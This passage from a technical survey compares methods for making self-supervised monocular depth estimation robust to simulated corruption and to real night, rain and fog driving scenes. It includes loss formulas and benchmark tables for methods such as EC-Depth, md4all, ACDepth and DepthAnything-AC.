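L = min pe(I, Î) + min pe(I, Î_alt)

where Î is the frame rebuilt with the depth from the clean image, and Î_alt is the same frame rebuilt with the depth from the altered one. Training on both together keeps the network from forgetting clean images.

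A second loss compares the depth maps of the clean and altered images pixel by pixel. At each pixel, whichever depth gives the better reconstruction serves as a pseudo-label for the other, and the penalty is log(|D_alt − D| + 1). ADDS-DepthNet and ITDFA had used daytime depth to supervise night depth, but not the reverse.

Robust-Depth's training augmentations overlap heavily with RoboDepth's corruptions. Saunders and colleagues list eleven of the 18 by name, including three kinds of noise, three kinds of blur, snow, frost and JPEG compression. They also use extreme brightness, rendered fog and rain, and artificial night. Robust-Depth has an Abs Rel of 0.123 on KITTI-C, against 0.161 for MonoViT, but because of the overlap, its score mainly measures how well it handles corruptions like those it was trained on.

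Versions of Robust-Depth with a convolutional backbone, each trained on one group of alterations, show how much robustness depends on training with similar alterations. The test images contained artificial weather and image damage like those used in training.

| Training alterations | Abs Rel, clean images | Abs Rel, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.115 | 0.133 |
| Weather and time of day | 0.120 | 0.145 |
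| Noise, blur and other image damage | 0.123 | 0.181 |
| Cropping, tiling, erasing and rescaling | 0.111 | 0.301 |

The last group, which has no counterpart in the test, gave the best result on clean images and by far the worst on altered ones. Random erasing alone did better, at 0.256, which fits the indoor results on masking. The comparison shows that varied training images are not enough if they vary in the wrong way, though it is an imperfect measure of overlap because cropping an image does not train a network to handle poor visibility.

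### EC-Depth: the same idea without the ban

After the competition, members of the IRUDepth team developed a related method without the restriction. *EC-Depth* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) draws its alterations from 18 types, which cover weather and lighting, sensor failure and movement, and data processing. KITTI-C has the same number of types and the same groups, so the network apparently trains on all of the test corruptions.

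Each training image appears once with slight colour changes and twice with strong corruption. The photometric loss applies only to the slightly changed version. A fourth depth map comes from switching off some of the network's features at random. The consistency loss again measures how far each depth map is from their mean, but it uses normalised inverse depth, which is larger for near objects. The same percentage disagreement therefore adds four times as much to the loss at 10 m as at 40 m. IRUDepth's formula, as published, uses depth itself, which gives more weight to distant points. Song and colleagues chose inverse depth because errors near the car matter more for driving.

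In a second training stage, a teacher network produces pseudo-labels for a student. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's earlier ones, which makes the teacher's predictions steadier. One filter discards pixels where the teacher's depth rebuilds the frame poorly, and another discards pixels where that depth changes too much under corruption.

The KITTI-C results show where the improvement came from:

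| Training | Abs Rel on KITTI-C |
|---|---|
| MonoViT | 0.161 |
| With random feature removal only | 0.158 |
| With one corrupted copy as well | 0.116 |
| With two corrupted copies | 0.115 |
| With the second stage and only one of the filters | 0.112 or 0.113 |
| With the second stage and both filters | 0.111 |

Nearly all of the gain came with the first corrupted copy, when the network began training on the test corruptions. The choice of loss mattered much less. When Song and colleagues kept the same corruptions but replaced their consistency loss with Robust-Depth's photometric loss, the error rose from 0.115 to 0.118. On clean images, the error stayed at 0.100 with the consistency loss, compared with 0.102 with the photometric loss.

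### What training on the test corruptions does to a score

EC-Depth's error on KITTI-C is only 0.011 above its error on clean images, but the improvement is much smaller on real images from other datasets. Song and colleagues tested the models on night images from nuScenes and on DrivingStereo, a driving dataset with 500 images for each of four weather conditions. None of the models had trained on either dataset.

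| Test images | MonoViT | Robust-Depth | EC-Depth | Change, EC-Depth against MonoViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-C, simulated | 0.161 | 0.123 | 0.111 | −31% |
| Night, nuScenes | 0.304 | 0.286 | 0.269 | −12% |
| Rain, DrivingStereo | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.162 | −7% |
| Fog, DrivingStereo | 0.109 | 0.105 | 0.105 | −4% |
| Sun, DrivingStereo | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.151 | +1% |
| Cloud, DrivingStereo | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.147 | +4% |

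Training on simulated corruption transfers to real rain and night scenes. EC-Depth beats Robust-Depth in rain, although only Robust-Depth trained on artificial rain. But a 31% improvement on KITTI-C shrinks to between 4% and 12% in real bad conditions, and both methods are slightly worse than MonoViT under clouds.

Besides overlap, the drop could also come from the cameras and cities, which differ from KITTI's. Training on artificial noise does not prepare a network for a different camera. The fog images seem to be an easy set, since MonoViT has a lower error in fog than in sunshine. Differences in the scenes probably hide part of the weather's effect.

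IRUDepth's small version, with the test corruptions banned from training, cut its backbone's error by 28%, from 0.172 to 0.123. The first stage of EC-Depth, with those corruptions allowed, cut the error by 29%, from 0.161 to 0.115. If these figures are comparable, training on a good mixture of other alterations works almost as well as training on the test corruptions themselves.

The competition and KITTI-C results may not be quite comparable. Monodepth2 has an error of 0.221 in the competition but 0.204 in the KITTI-C results that Song and colleagues list, so the test images may not have been identical. The MonoViT results are inconclusive, because one team measured 0.172 and another 0.160, against 0.161 on KITTI-C. IRUDepth may also have benefited from training operations that resemble the test corruptions. Training a network on nine of the 18 corruptions, testing it on the other nine,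 and then repeating the experiment with the halves swapped would settle this. Keeping all the types of noise in the same half would be important, because a network trained on Gaussian noise has already seen something similar to shot noise.

Until someone does this, a KITTI-C score is hard to interpret without the list of alterations used in training. A score like IRUDepth's is evidence of how well a network handles unfamiliar damage, while EC-Depth's shows how well a network can learn to handle damage that its developers anticipated. The second kind of score is also useful, because the engineers of a particular car know a good deal about how its camera fails.

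### Newer sources of consistency

Later methods stabilize the depth estimate using something other than a clean copy of the image. Gao and colleagues train with object information from the Segment Anything Model, a general network that outlines objects. *Learning Depth from Past Selves* describes SEC-Depth, which builds comparison models from the network's own parameters at earlier stages of training and contrasts the current network with them to limit the loss of accuracy in rain and fog. Large general-purpose models such as DepthAnything-AC also use consistency training.

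*Out-of-distribution monocular depth estimation with local invariant regression* uses a consistency loss based on the histogram of oriented gradients, a much older tool that records the directions of the edges in each small patch of an image. The loss trains the network to preserve local shapes under corruption. Edge directions do not change when a whole image becomes darker or loses contrast evenly, so they are a sensible guide in those conditions. Strong noise is harder to handle because it creates false edges in every direction.

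## Training for real night, rain and fog on the road, 2023 to 2026

The methods that did best on KITTI-C improved much less on real night and rain. Other researchers worked on those conditions directly and tested on nuScenes and RobotCar. In 2023, Gasperini and colleagues introduced md4all, whose approach later work followed. It trains one network for all conditions instead of using a separate encoder for night or rain. The network receives night and rain images but learns the correct depth from clear ones.

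### Clear-day depth for bad-weather images

Training with md4all has four steps:

1. Train an image translator on clear, night and rainy images, which need not show the same places.
2. Turn every clear training image into a night copy and a rainy copy.
3. Feed the depth network equal numbers of clear, night and rainy images.
4. Whichever version the network receives, compute the loss from the clear original.

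Gasperini and colleagues use ForkGAN, a relative of CycleGAN, to turn daytime images into nighttime ones. They chose this direction because removing detail from an image is easier than adding it.

The method has three versions. In md4all-AD ("always daytime"), the depth network may see a night copy, but the photometric loss and the camera motion come from the clear frames, much as in Robust-Depth. The second version, md4all-DD ("day distillation"), drops the photometric loss, which fails at night. A frozen teacher, trained only on clear days, estimates depth from the clear image, and the student has to reproduce it from whichever version it receives:

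L = (1/N)·Σ |D_student − D_teacher| / D_student

The third version is supervised and uses AdaBins. Each translated rainy image is paired with the lidar measurements from the clear drive, so the network never learns from lidar errors caused by rain. The version trains on real night images because lidar works well in the dark.

The two self-supervised versions also learn scale. The car's speed and the time between frames give the distance the camera travelled, and training penalises predicted camera motion whose length differs from that distance. The network then predicts depth in metres without the median correction that Monodepth2 needs.

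On nuScenes at night, md4all-DD had an Abs Rel of 0.192, compared with 0.242 for the same network trained only on clear days. Its error was also lower in daytime rain (0.141 compared with 0.157) and on rainy nights (0.214 compared with 0.268), but slightly higher on clear days (0.137 compared with 0.133). On RobotCar at night, the error fell from 0.391 to 0.122. Part of that drop probably comes from correcting the overall scale, because plain Monodepth2, whose scale the evaluators correct, scored 0.303 on the same images.

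Training md4all-DD with only night copies also helped in rain, where its error was 0.143. A version trained with only rainy copies had an error of 0.250 at night, no better than the clear-day network.

Another experiment suggests that imperfect translation can be useful. When Gasperini and colleagues trained ordinary Monodepth2 on clear days and real nights, its night error was 2.454, compared with 0.266 when they used a similar proportion of translated nights instead. They explain that the artificial noise and lighting are more consistent from frame to frame, so frames can still be matched using the photometric loss. A perfect translator would have made this matching fail again, except in versions like md4all-AD and md4all-DD, which compute the loss on clear images.

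The supervised results show how much harm bad lidar does (Abs Rel on nuScenes):

| Training of AdaBins | Clear day | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear days only | 0.114 | 0.334 | 0.154 |
| All real images | 0.138 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| md4all with translated rain | 0.105 | 0.264 | 0.138 |
| md4all with translated rain and real nights | 0.121 | 0.182 | 0.156 |

Adding real night and rain images made AdaBins worse in rain than training on clear days alone. Training with translated rain images gave the best results in rain and on clear days. Then adding real night images greatly improved results at night but cancelled the gain in rain. By this measure, the supervised version has a trade-off between conditions, although Gasperini and colleagues report none from training one model for all conditions.

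### Adding harder weather in stages

In *WeatherDepth*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) argued that weather varies in severity, and that a network may learn poorly if training starts with the most severe conditions. They made six altered copies of each KITTI image and trained in three stages. The first uses sunny images with small colour changes. The second adds wet ground, lying snow, droplets on the lens and fog with 150 m visibility. The third adds falling rain and snow, and fog with 75 m visibility. Training moves to the next stage when the self-supervised loss stops falling.

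A consistency loss compares the network's depth prediction for the current image with its prediction for an easier version of the same scene, to keep the network from forgetting what it learned in earlier stages. This increased training time by about 14% in one test, whereas Robust-Depth's two-way comparison nearly doubled training time.

The next table gives Abs Rel for MonoViT under each kind of training. The rain and fog images come from DrivingStereo, and the snow images from CADC, a Canadian winter driving dataset.

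| Training | Rain | Fog | Snow | Sunny KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny images only | 0.175 | 0.109 | 0.297 | 0.099 |
| All weather mixed from the start | 0.163 | 0.112 | 0.305 | 0.104 |
| In stages | 0.156 | 0.106 | 0.306 | 0.100 |
| In stages, with the consistency loss | 0.158 | 0.110 | 0.279 | 0.099 |

In rain and fog, training in stages beat mixed training, but results in snow improved only with the consistency loss. The snow test is not fully independent, because the translator that added snow to the ground was trained on CADC images.

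The complete method brought no improvement in fog. The 0.105 that Wang and colleagues report for fog in their main comparison comes from the second-stage model, which they chose because the fog in DrivingStereo is light. A car on the road would need some way to choose between that model and the complete one.

### Letting diffusion models draw the weather

ForkGAN needs many real images taken in adverse conditions. For nuScenes nights, Gasperini and colleagues first trained it on 27,971 night images from another dataset, BDD100K. *Diffusion Models for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Tosi, Zama Ramirez and Poggi, 2024) removes this requirement. The method estimates the depth of an image taken in clear conditions, then gives the depth map and a text prompt describing night or rain to T2I-Adapter, which steers a diffusion model to generate a new image with roughly the same geometry. The depth network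 trains on the new image with the original depth map as its pseudo-label.

With md4all's network, this gave errors between 0.188 and 0.197 on nuScenes nights, depending on which model supplied the depth map used to generate the images. md4all-DD's error was about the same, at 0.192, although Tosi and colleagues used no night or rain images from the target dataset. On RobotCar nights, their errors were slightly higher than md4all-DD's, at 0.129 to 0.139 against 0.122. The diffusion model was presumably trained on many night and rain pictures, so the method relies on someone else having collected them.

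The method also works on networks that already have broad training. Tosi and colleagues fine-tuned Depth Anything, a general-purpose model, on about 33,000 clear images from five other driving datasets and generated copies of those images. The model's error on nuScenes fell from 0.291 to 0.250 at night and from 0.167 to 0.154 in rain.

*Always Clear Depth* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) criticises T2I-Adapter because the images it generates from a depth map and a sentence can differ considerably from the original scene. Its own method, ACDepth, starts from the clear photograph and translates it in one step with a diffusion model. Small sets of added weights, called LoRA adapters, are fine-tuned for each condition. For nuScenes, 500 images of each condition were enough. RobotCar required more because its street lighting is uneven. Its night error fell from 0.129 with 500 random night images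 to 0.121 with 4,000, and was 0.124 with 500 hand-picked, well-lit images.

ACDepth also takes ranking guidance from Depth Anything V2. During training, it finds the 5% of pixels where the student's depth differs most from the teacher's, and pairs some of them with pixels elsewhere. Depth Anything V2's predictions determine which pixel in each pair is treated as farther away, or whether the two are treated as about equally far because their values differ by less than 15%. The training loss penalizes the student for getting the order wrong. Because the order doesn't depend on scale, a model that predicts relative depth can guide one that predicts depth in metres.

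On nuScenes, ACDepth's Abs Rel is 2.50% lower than md4all-DD's at night (0.1873 against 0.1921) and 2.61% lower in rain (0.1377 against 0.1414). The ranking contributes little of the night gain. In a test of the components, the night Abs Rel is 0.1883 with distillation on the new translated images alone, 0.1879 with the ranking added, and 0.1872 with a third component that aligns the features of clear and altered images. In rain, the ranking and the feature alignment reduce the error only when used together, from 0.1404 to 0.1377.

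### Returning to real night and rain

A network trained only on artificial night images is less accurate on real ones. In *Synthetic-to-Real Self-supervised Robust Depth Estimation*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their first-stage model's Abs Rel was 70% higher on real night images than on translated ones. Their method, Syn2Real-Depth, therefore adds a second stage of training on real night and rain images without measured depth.

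The first stage resembles md4all-DD, but with Manydepth, a network that can also compare two successive frames. In the second stage, the model from the first stage supplies pseudo-labels for real images. Some of these are wrong, so Yan and colleagues compare them with the estimates of a model trained only on clear days and give each pixel the weight

W = exp(−β·|D_syn − D_day| / D_syn) + ε

Pixels get full weight where the two models agree and little weight where they disagree. Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake, particularly when one learned from the other.

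Another loss compares the distribution of predicted depths with that on clear days. Yan and colleagues had found that their first-stage model placed too much of a night scene nearby and too much of a rainy scene far away. Like RNW's prior, this correction assumes that streets at night or in rain have the same mix of distances as streets on clear days.

With two frames as input, the night error was 0.1713, compared with 0.1865 for Manydepth with md4all's training. More than half of the improvement came from the second stage. Unweighted pseudo-labels on real images reduced the error only slightly, from 0.1809 to 0.1781.

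RoSAMDepth, the method of Gao and colleagues, starts from Syn2Real-Depth's first-stage model and changes the second stage. The Segment Anything Model divides each training image into regions, which mostly correspond to objects or their parts. The method uses the regions in three ways:

- It trains the network to produce similar features within a region and different ones across regions.
- It looks for pixels whose depth is far from the region's average, gives their pseudo-labels less weight and pulls the student towards the average. Regions with widely varying depth, such as roads, get a looser limit.
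- It judges pseudo-labels by the average photometric error of a whole region.

The third idea is to average the pixel checks over a region, because checking pixels one by one can miss errors. If the teacher places a car at the wrong distance, the pixels inside a uniformly coloured door still match their neighbours, and only the edges reveal the error. Averaging lowers the weight of the whole car. It can't correct an error that affects the whole region in the same way, such as one caused by a headlight beam moving with the camera.

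The segmentation happens before training, so it adds no computation in the car. RoSAMDepth lowers Syn2Real-Depth's single-frame night error by 2.8%, from 0.1792 to 0.1742.

### Where three years of work have led

The table gives Abs Rel for single images. Ground truth extends to 80 m on nuScenes and 50 m on RobotCar, and all rows use the same test splits.

| Method | Alignment to ground truth | nuScenes clear day | nuScenes night | nuScenes rain | RobotCar day | RobotCar night |
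|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, clear days only | Median scaling | 0.137 | 0.283 | 0.173 | 0.120 | 0.303 |
| md4all's starting network, clear days only | None | 0.133 | 0.242 | 0.157 | 0.121 | 0.391 |
| md4all-AD | None | 0.152 | 0.219 | 0.160 | 0.111 | 0.122 |
| md4all-DD | None | 0.137 | 0.192 | 0.141 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| Tosi and colleagues, drawing guided by Depth Anything | Unclear | 0.128 | 0.191 | 0.139 | 0.119 | 0.129 |
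| ACDepth | None | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.138 | 0.111 | 0.121 |
| Syn2Real-Depth | Apparently none | 0.124 | 0.179 | 0.133 | 0.106 | 0.110 |
| RoSAMDepth | Apparently none | 0.117 | 0.174 | 0.130 | 0.101 | 0.107 |

It is unclear whether Tosi and colleagues fitted their models' predictions to the ground truth. Their text describes a least-squares fit, but their table marks these models as having learned scale from the car's speed. Jiang and colleagues list the nuScenes scores as fitted. If they are right, those scores benefited from a fit that md4all-DD's did not have. The last two methods also use a different network and train on real night and rain images, so training technique alone does not explain their lead. WeatherDepth is missing because its developers trained on KITTI and tested on other datasets.

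Most of the progress at night came with md4all-DD, which lowered the error by 0.050. Later methods lowered it by a further 0.018 over the next three years. Clear-day scores improved by about as much in that time, so these methods seem to have improved depth estimation in general rather than at night in particular. The gap between day and night on nuScenes has not narrowed. δ1 is 84.6% by day and 71.1% at night for md4all-DD, a difference of 13.5 points, and 86.1% and 72.5% for RoSAMDepth, a difference of 13.6 points.

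### What the real test sets can measure

The differences between recent methods are small, and so are the test sets. nuScenes has 602 night and 1,088 rainy test images, and DrivingStereo has 500 for each kind of weather. These images are also not independent. nuScenes has about 40 test images per clip, so its night images come from only about 15 clips. ACDepth's advantage over md4all-DD at night would disappear if its error on a single clip rose by 0.07. RobotCar's 709 night images still come from the single evening drive that the early night methods used.

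Errors in the lidar ground truth also affect the scores. Merging lidar scans can misplace cars, so Gasperini and colleagues score predictions on nuScenes against single scans, which leave most pixels unchecked. They also warn that a perfect depth map would not get a perfect score in rain. If a wet road made 3% of the lidar points read 15 m where the surface is 10 m away, a perfect depth map would have an Abs Rel of 0.01 instead of 0. That error is more than twice the difference between ACDepth and md4all-DD in rain.

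Missing points can distort the result even more than wrong ones, because no score can count an error on an object that the lidar missed. *MetricAnything* (2026) describes a test vehicle whose lidar produced many false points or completely missed critical objects in rain and fog.

Gasperini and colleagues tested md4all on DENSE, a dataset with real fog and snow. It lowered Monodepth2's error from 0.170 to 0.152 in light fog, but only from 0.180 to 0.179 in snow. All their results were better in dense fog than in light fog, because dense fog left only a few lidar points to test against, all close to the car. They concluded that DENSE is unsuitable for testing depth estimation. Wang and colleagues filtered snowflakes out of CADC's lidar data before using it for their snow test.

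No one can photograph the same moment in both clear and bad weather. RobotCar comes closest, since its daytime drive covers the same route a week before the night drive, but the traffic is different. Researchers can therefore use a real test set to compare models in rain, but not to measure how much of a model's error the rain caused. Simulated corruption lets them measure that directly.

Scores for the same method vary between papers. On DrivingStereo, Yan and colleagues report an error for md4all of 0.182 in rain and 0.126 in fog, while Jiang and colleagues report 0.171 and 0.135. For Robust-Depth in rain, Yan and colleagues report 0.262 and Wang and colleagues report 0.167, probably because the training data or the scaling differed. Newer general-purpose models are also hard to compare. *OpenDepth* (2026), for example, uses 500 nuScenes night images and only 186 from RobotCar, so its scores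 do not belong in the table above.

### When the image does not contain the answer

Better training can help a network use faint detail in an image, but Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adapting Depth Anything to Adverse Imaging Conditions with Events* that no amount of pre-training can fully recover structure the camera failed to record. If a stretch of road produces the same black pixels whether it is empty or has an unlit pedestrian on it, a network has to estimate the same depth in both cases.

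This is true but incomplete, because a network can often guess well. Roads are flat and buildings continue behind glare, so it can fill in a dark patch from its surroundings. The large gains of md4all-DD also show that night images contain much more information than a day-trained network can use. Guessing is most dangerous for objects that can't be predicted from their surroundings, such as the pedestrian.

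The loss used in md4all-DD should push the student network towards larger depths where the image is ambiguous, because it divides the error by the student's prediction. Suppose a dark patch could be either an obstacle 20 m away or open road 60 m away. Predicting 60 m when the truth is 20 m gives a loss of 40/60, or 0.67, while predicting 20 m when the truth is 60 m gives 40/20, or 2. Predicting 60 m therefore gives the lower average loss unless the chance of an obstacle is above 75%. If the loss divided by the teacher's depth instead, predicting 20 m would give the lower average loss once that chance passed 25%.

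ACDepth, Syn2Real-Depth and RoSAMDepth all use the same form of loss. Its practical effect is uncertain, because Yan and colleagues found too many distant predictions in rain but too many near ones at night. The tests of these methods don't measure how often a network misses an obstacle in the dark.

*Beyond Visual Ambiguity* (2026) adds a long written description of the scene to the network's input and reports 22.0% lower depth error in adverse weather. The description can supply knowledge about what usually appears in such a scene, but if it comes from the same image, it can't reveal an object that the camera missed.

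Peng and colleagues add a second sensor, an event camera. Each pixel independently signals changes in brightness, so the camera can capture very fast motion and scenes with both very dark and very bright areas. Their method, ADAE, leaves Depth Anything unchanged and trains an event encoder and an adapter that mixes event features into the model.

Two extra losses guide how the network mixes the photograph with the event data. For extreme light, the training program measures the entropy, or variety of values, in each patch of both. If the normalised entropy is 0.6 for the events and 0.2 for the photograph, the events get a weight of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. For motion blur, the program uses the events to work out how object edges moved during the exposure, and trains the network to keep foreground and background features separate at those edges.

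The main test uses driving images with artificial blur and lighting changes. The lighting formula multiplies each brightness value's distance from mid-grey by a set factor, then clips the result to the valid range. With a factor of 3, the darkest third of the range becomes pure black and the brightest third pure white.

| Test images | Abs Rel, Depth Anything V2 | Abs Rel, ADAE | δ1, Depth Anything V2 | δ1, ADAE |
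|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, extreme light | 0.344 | 0.233 | 0.905 | 0.929 |
| Artificial, normal light | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.906 | 0.914 |
| Real blur, EVRB | 0.969 | 0.792 | 0.364 | 0.350 |
| Real blur, NCER | 0.360 | 0.395 | 0.634 | 0.700 |
| Real blur, RELED | 0.815 | 0.676 | 0.421 | 0.486 |

Events reduced the error by about a third in regions of extreme light and changed little elsewhere. Of the three datasets with real blur, only RELED improved on both measures. A separate measure of errors at depth edges got slightly worse on two of the three, although the blur component was meant to sharpen edges. Removing the two extra losses made little difference, raising the overall Abs Rel from 0.1444 to 0.1466.

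The ground truth for all five rows is Depth Anything's output on the clean version of each image. The scores therefore measure how well ADAE recovers that output, including its mistakes. In the artificial test, the events also come from the original recording, so the simulated darkness does not affect them as real darkness might.

The MVSEC dataset contains real night driving, so testing on it avoids the artificial lighting. ADAE had lower error there than three earlier methods that combine event-camera data with images on one daytime and two night sequences. On the third night sequence, one of those methods, ER-F2D, had slightly lower error (2.78 against ADAE's 2.89).

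The method needs a second camera, which has to stay aligned and synchronised with the first, and an extra encoder and adapter that run alongside Depth Anything. Training took 100 passes through the data on six high-end graphics cards. It also requires recordings that include events, which most driving datasets lack. An event camera records little when neither the car nor the scene moves. Peng and colleagues tested the method in extreme light and blur, but not in fog, which scatters light before it reaches either camera.

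## Large general-purpose depth models under corruption, 2024 to 2026

The methods described so far mostly train a network on street scenes and prepare it for particular kinds of corruption. Developers of depth foundation models instead train one model on very large, mixed image collections and use it on new scenes without retraining. They aimed mainly for accuracy on ordinary photographs, but many of the models also perform well on corrupted images. In one test, Depth Anything V2 correctly ordered 86.2% of point pairs by distance in blurred images, while EC-Depth, which was trained on simulated corruption, correctly ordered 75.3% in clean images.

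### How the main models learn

The first Depth Anything model (2024) owes its accuracy mainly to the amount of training data, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. Its developers collected 1.5 million images with depth labels and 62 million without, and trained in three steps:

1. A teacher network learns from the labelled images.
2. The teacher estimates depth for the unlabelled images, which gives pseudo-labels.
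3. A student network receives altered copies of the unlabelled images, with strong colour changes, blur or pieces of other images pasted in. It learns to reproduce the depth that the teacher estimated from the unaltered images.

Depth Anything V2 trained its teacher model only on rendered scenes, which have exact ground truth at every pixel. Depth Anything 3 (2025) also handles several views of the same scene.

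Apple's *Depth Pro* (2024) predicts depth in metres. It estimates the focal length from the image, so it needs no information about the camera.

Marigold is a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, fine-tuned on a small set of rendered scenes. The network receives the encoded photograph and random noise, then removes the noise step by step until a depth map remains. This takes about 24 seconds for a 578 × 578 pixel image, so successors such as Lotus predict depth in a single step.

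### Why this training might help with corruption

Large image collections already contain haze, noise, blur, compression and some bad weather. The unlabelled training images for Depth Anything include BDD100K, the driving dataset that supplied md4all's extra night images. Virtual KITTI 2, one of the rendered datasets used to train Depth Anything V2, includes fog and rain. A "zero-shot" model has not trained on the test dataset, but it may have trained on images of night or fog.

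The student's training is also a form of consistency training, much like the methods used in the RoboDepth competition but on far more images. It included blur and colour changes from the start.

The backbone is the third possible source of robustness. The Depth Anything models start from DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled images. In training, the network learns to produce matching features for differently cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of a photograph. It also learns to predict the features of hidden patches. DINOv3 extends the approach to about 1.7 billion images. A depth model built on such features may inherit their tolerance of changes in appearance.

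Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested the backbone more directly. They used the largest DINOv2 model with its weights frozen and a published one-layer depth head for NYU Depth V2. The RMSE was 0.35 m on clean images and rose as follows:

| Alteration | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.35 m |
| Brightness | 0.36 m |
| JPEG compression, Gaussian noise | 0.37 m |
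| Fog, glass blur, elastic transformation | 0.38 m |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 m |
| Frost | 0.47 m |

A head this simple can do little to repair damaged features, so most of this tolerance probably comes from DINOv2. But the alterations were mild. The strongest Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.10 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 in ImageNet-C, and the lowest JPEG quality was 30, compared with 7 in ImageNet-C. Even so, frost raised the error by about a third.

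The study also measured how far a model's features move when an image changes. For each image, it calculated the radius of the smallest ball that contains the features of all the altered versions. A radius of 0 means the features don't change, and 1 is the worst case. The study compared DINOv2 with CLIP, a network of the same size trained on images with captions. On ImageNet photographs, DINOv2's radius was smaller under JPEG compression (0.038 against 0.084) but larger under defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108).

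### Robustness without special training

Comparisons between models with similar clean scores give the best evidence that general-purpose models are more robust. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested several models on KITTI and four KITTI-C corruptions in *Depth Anything at Any Condition*. The table gives Abs Rel after fitting the predictions to the ground truth.

| Model | Clean KITTI | Dark | Snow | Motion blur | Gaussian noise |
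|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaDepth | 0.085 | 0.163 | 0.338 | 0.234 | 0.274 |
| Depth Pro | 0.068 | 0.145 | 0.197 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 0.083 | 0.130 | 0.115 | 0.127 | 0.157 |

DynaDepth, which was trained on KITTI, and Depth Anything V2, which was not, are almost equally accurate on clean images, but in snow DynaDepth's error is nearly three times as high. Snow was the most damaging corruption for most models in the 2023 benchmark, but it is the least damaging of the four for Depth Anything V2.

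Depth Pro is the most accurate of the three on clean images but has higher errors than Depth Anything V2 under every corruption. The pattern is similar when the scene itself changes. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) found Depth Pro best at the detailed shape of objects but less robust than other models. Broad training does not guarantee robustness, and accuracy on clean images remains a poor guide to it.

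Depth Anything 3's published scores are mainly for clean images. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, its Abs Rel on KITTI is 0.072, compared with 0.095 for Depth Anything V2 under the fit that suits V2 better. This lead may not carry over to fog or noise, because Depth Pro's lead over V2 on clean KITTI disappeared under corruption.

### How DepthAnything-AC works

Sun and colleagues tried to make the smallest Depth Anything V2 model more robust by fine-tuning it, which produced DepthAnything-AC. Bad-weather images rarely come with good depth maps, and the original model's estimates for them are too unreliable to use as pseudo-labels. The researchers therefore took 540,000 images, nearly all from ordinary conditions, and degraded them artificially. The method needs no depth labels and uses less than 1% as many images as the Depth Anything series.

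Each training image appears in a lightly altered version, x, and a degraded version, x′, with darkness, fog, snow, blur or reduced contrast. Let F be the model in training and F₀ a frozen copy of the original. The training loss is the average of three parts:

- The consistency loss ℓ(F(x), F(x′)) penalises different depth maps for the two versions.
- The distillation loss ℓ(F(x), F₀(x)) penalises the model for departing from the original on the lightly altered version.
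- The spatial distance constraint compares distances between patches in F(x′) and F₀(x).

The function ℓ compares two maps of inverse depth, y and z, after removing their scale and shift:

ℓ(y, z) = (1/N)·Σ |(yⱼ − t(y))/s(y) − (zⱼ − t(z))/s(z)|

Here t is the mean of a map and s is the average distance of its values from that mean. Suppose the model outputs 1, 2 and 6 for three points in the clean image and 3, 5 and 13 for the same points in the foggy one. Then t is 3 for the clean image and 7 for the foggy one, and s is 2 and 4. Subtracting t and dividing by s turns both sets into −1, −0.5 and 1.5, so the loss is zero. Training therefore rewards the model for keeping the shape of the scene in fog, but not for keeping the overall scale stable.

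The frozen copy keeps the model from becoming consistent but inaccurate, as the photometric loss did in IRUDepth. In their perturbation study, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP so that an image and its JPEG-compressed copies had similar features, and added a second loss that kept the features close to the original model's. When the two losses had equal weights, classification accuracy stayed at 68%. Without the second loss, the features hardly changed under compression, but accuracy fell to 0.16%.

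The spatial distance constraint is meant to keep object edges sharp. For every pair of patches, it combines their distance in the image, p, with the difference in their predicted inverse depth, q:

S = √(p² + q²)

The loss is the squared difference between S in the degraded image and S in the frozen model's map of the clean one. The value of p is the same in both, so it only changes how much an error in q counts. Suppose blur reduces q from 0.4 to 0.1 across the edge of a car. For neighbouring patches with p = 0.03, S falls from 0.401 to 0.104, which adds 0.088 to the loss. For patches far apart, with p = 0.8, S falls only from 0.894 to 0.806, which adds 0.008. The same error counts about 11 times as much between neighbours, where it would blur an outline.

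### Small gains on DA-2K and almost none on KITTI-C

The main test uses DA-2K, a set of about 2,000 point pairs in varied photographs. For each pair, a model must identify the nearer point, so random guessing would score about 0.5. *Depth Anything V2* (2024) introduced the set because older benchmarks have faulty labels, little variety and low resolution. Sun and colleagues added darkness, fog, snow and blur to its images.

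| Model | Clean | Dark | Fog | Snow | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC-Depth | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.701 |
| Depth Pro | 0.947 | 0.872 | 0.902 | 0.793 | 0.772 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.880 | 0.862 |
| DepthAnything-AC | 0.953 | 0.923 | 0.929 | 0.892 | 0.880 |

DepthAnything-AC is more accurate than Depth Anything V2 under all four corruptions and no worse on clean images. The differences are small, about 26 more correct pairs in the dark and 36 under blur. On average, V2 loses 0.059 of its accuracy under corruption, and the new training recovers about a fifth of that. Because this training uses the same kinds of corruption as the test, which V2's did not in this form, the gains are weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

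On KITTI-C the gain nearly disappears. Abs Rel error stays at 0.130 in the dark and falls by 0.001 in snow and under motion blur. It falls most under Gaussian noise, from 0.157 to 0.153. In real conditions, it does not change in rain or fog on DrivingStereo and falls from 0.200 to 0.198 on nuScenes nights. The only clear improvement is on RobotCar nights, where it falls from 0.239 to 0.227.

Sun and colleagues attribute the weak results to the older test sets, whose sparse and noisy ground truth misses fine detail. This explanation is plausible because the method mainly sharpens edges. DA-2K is also more sensitive because its creators selected many pairs of points on which existing models disagreed. Still, a car needs accurate distances as well as correct judgments of which points are closer, and there is little evidence that DepthAnything-AC makes distances more accurate.

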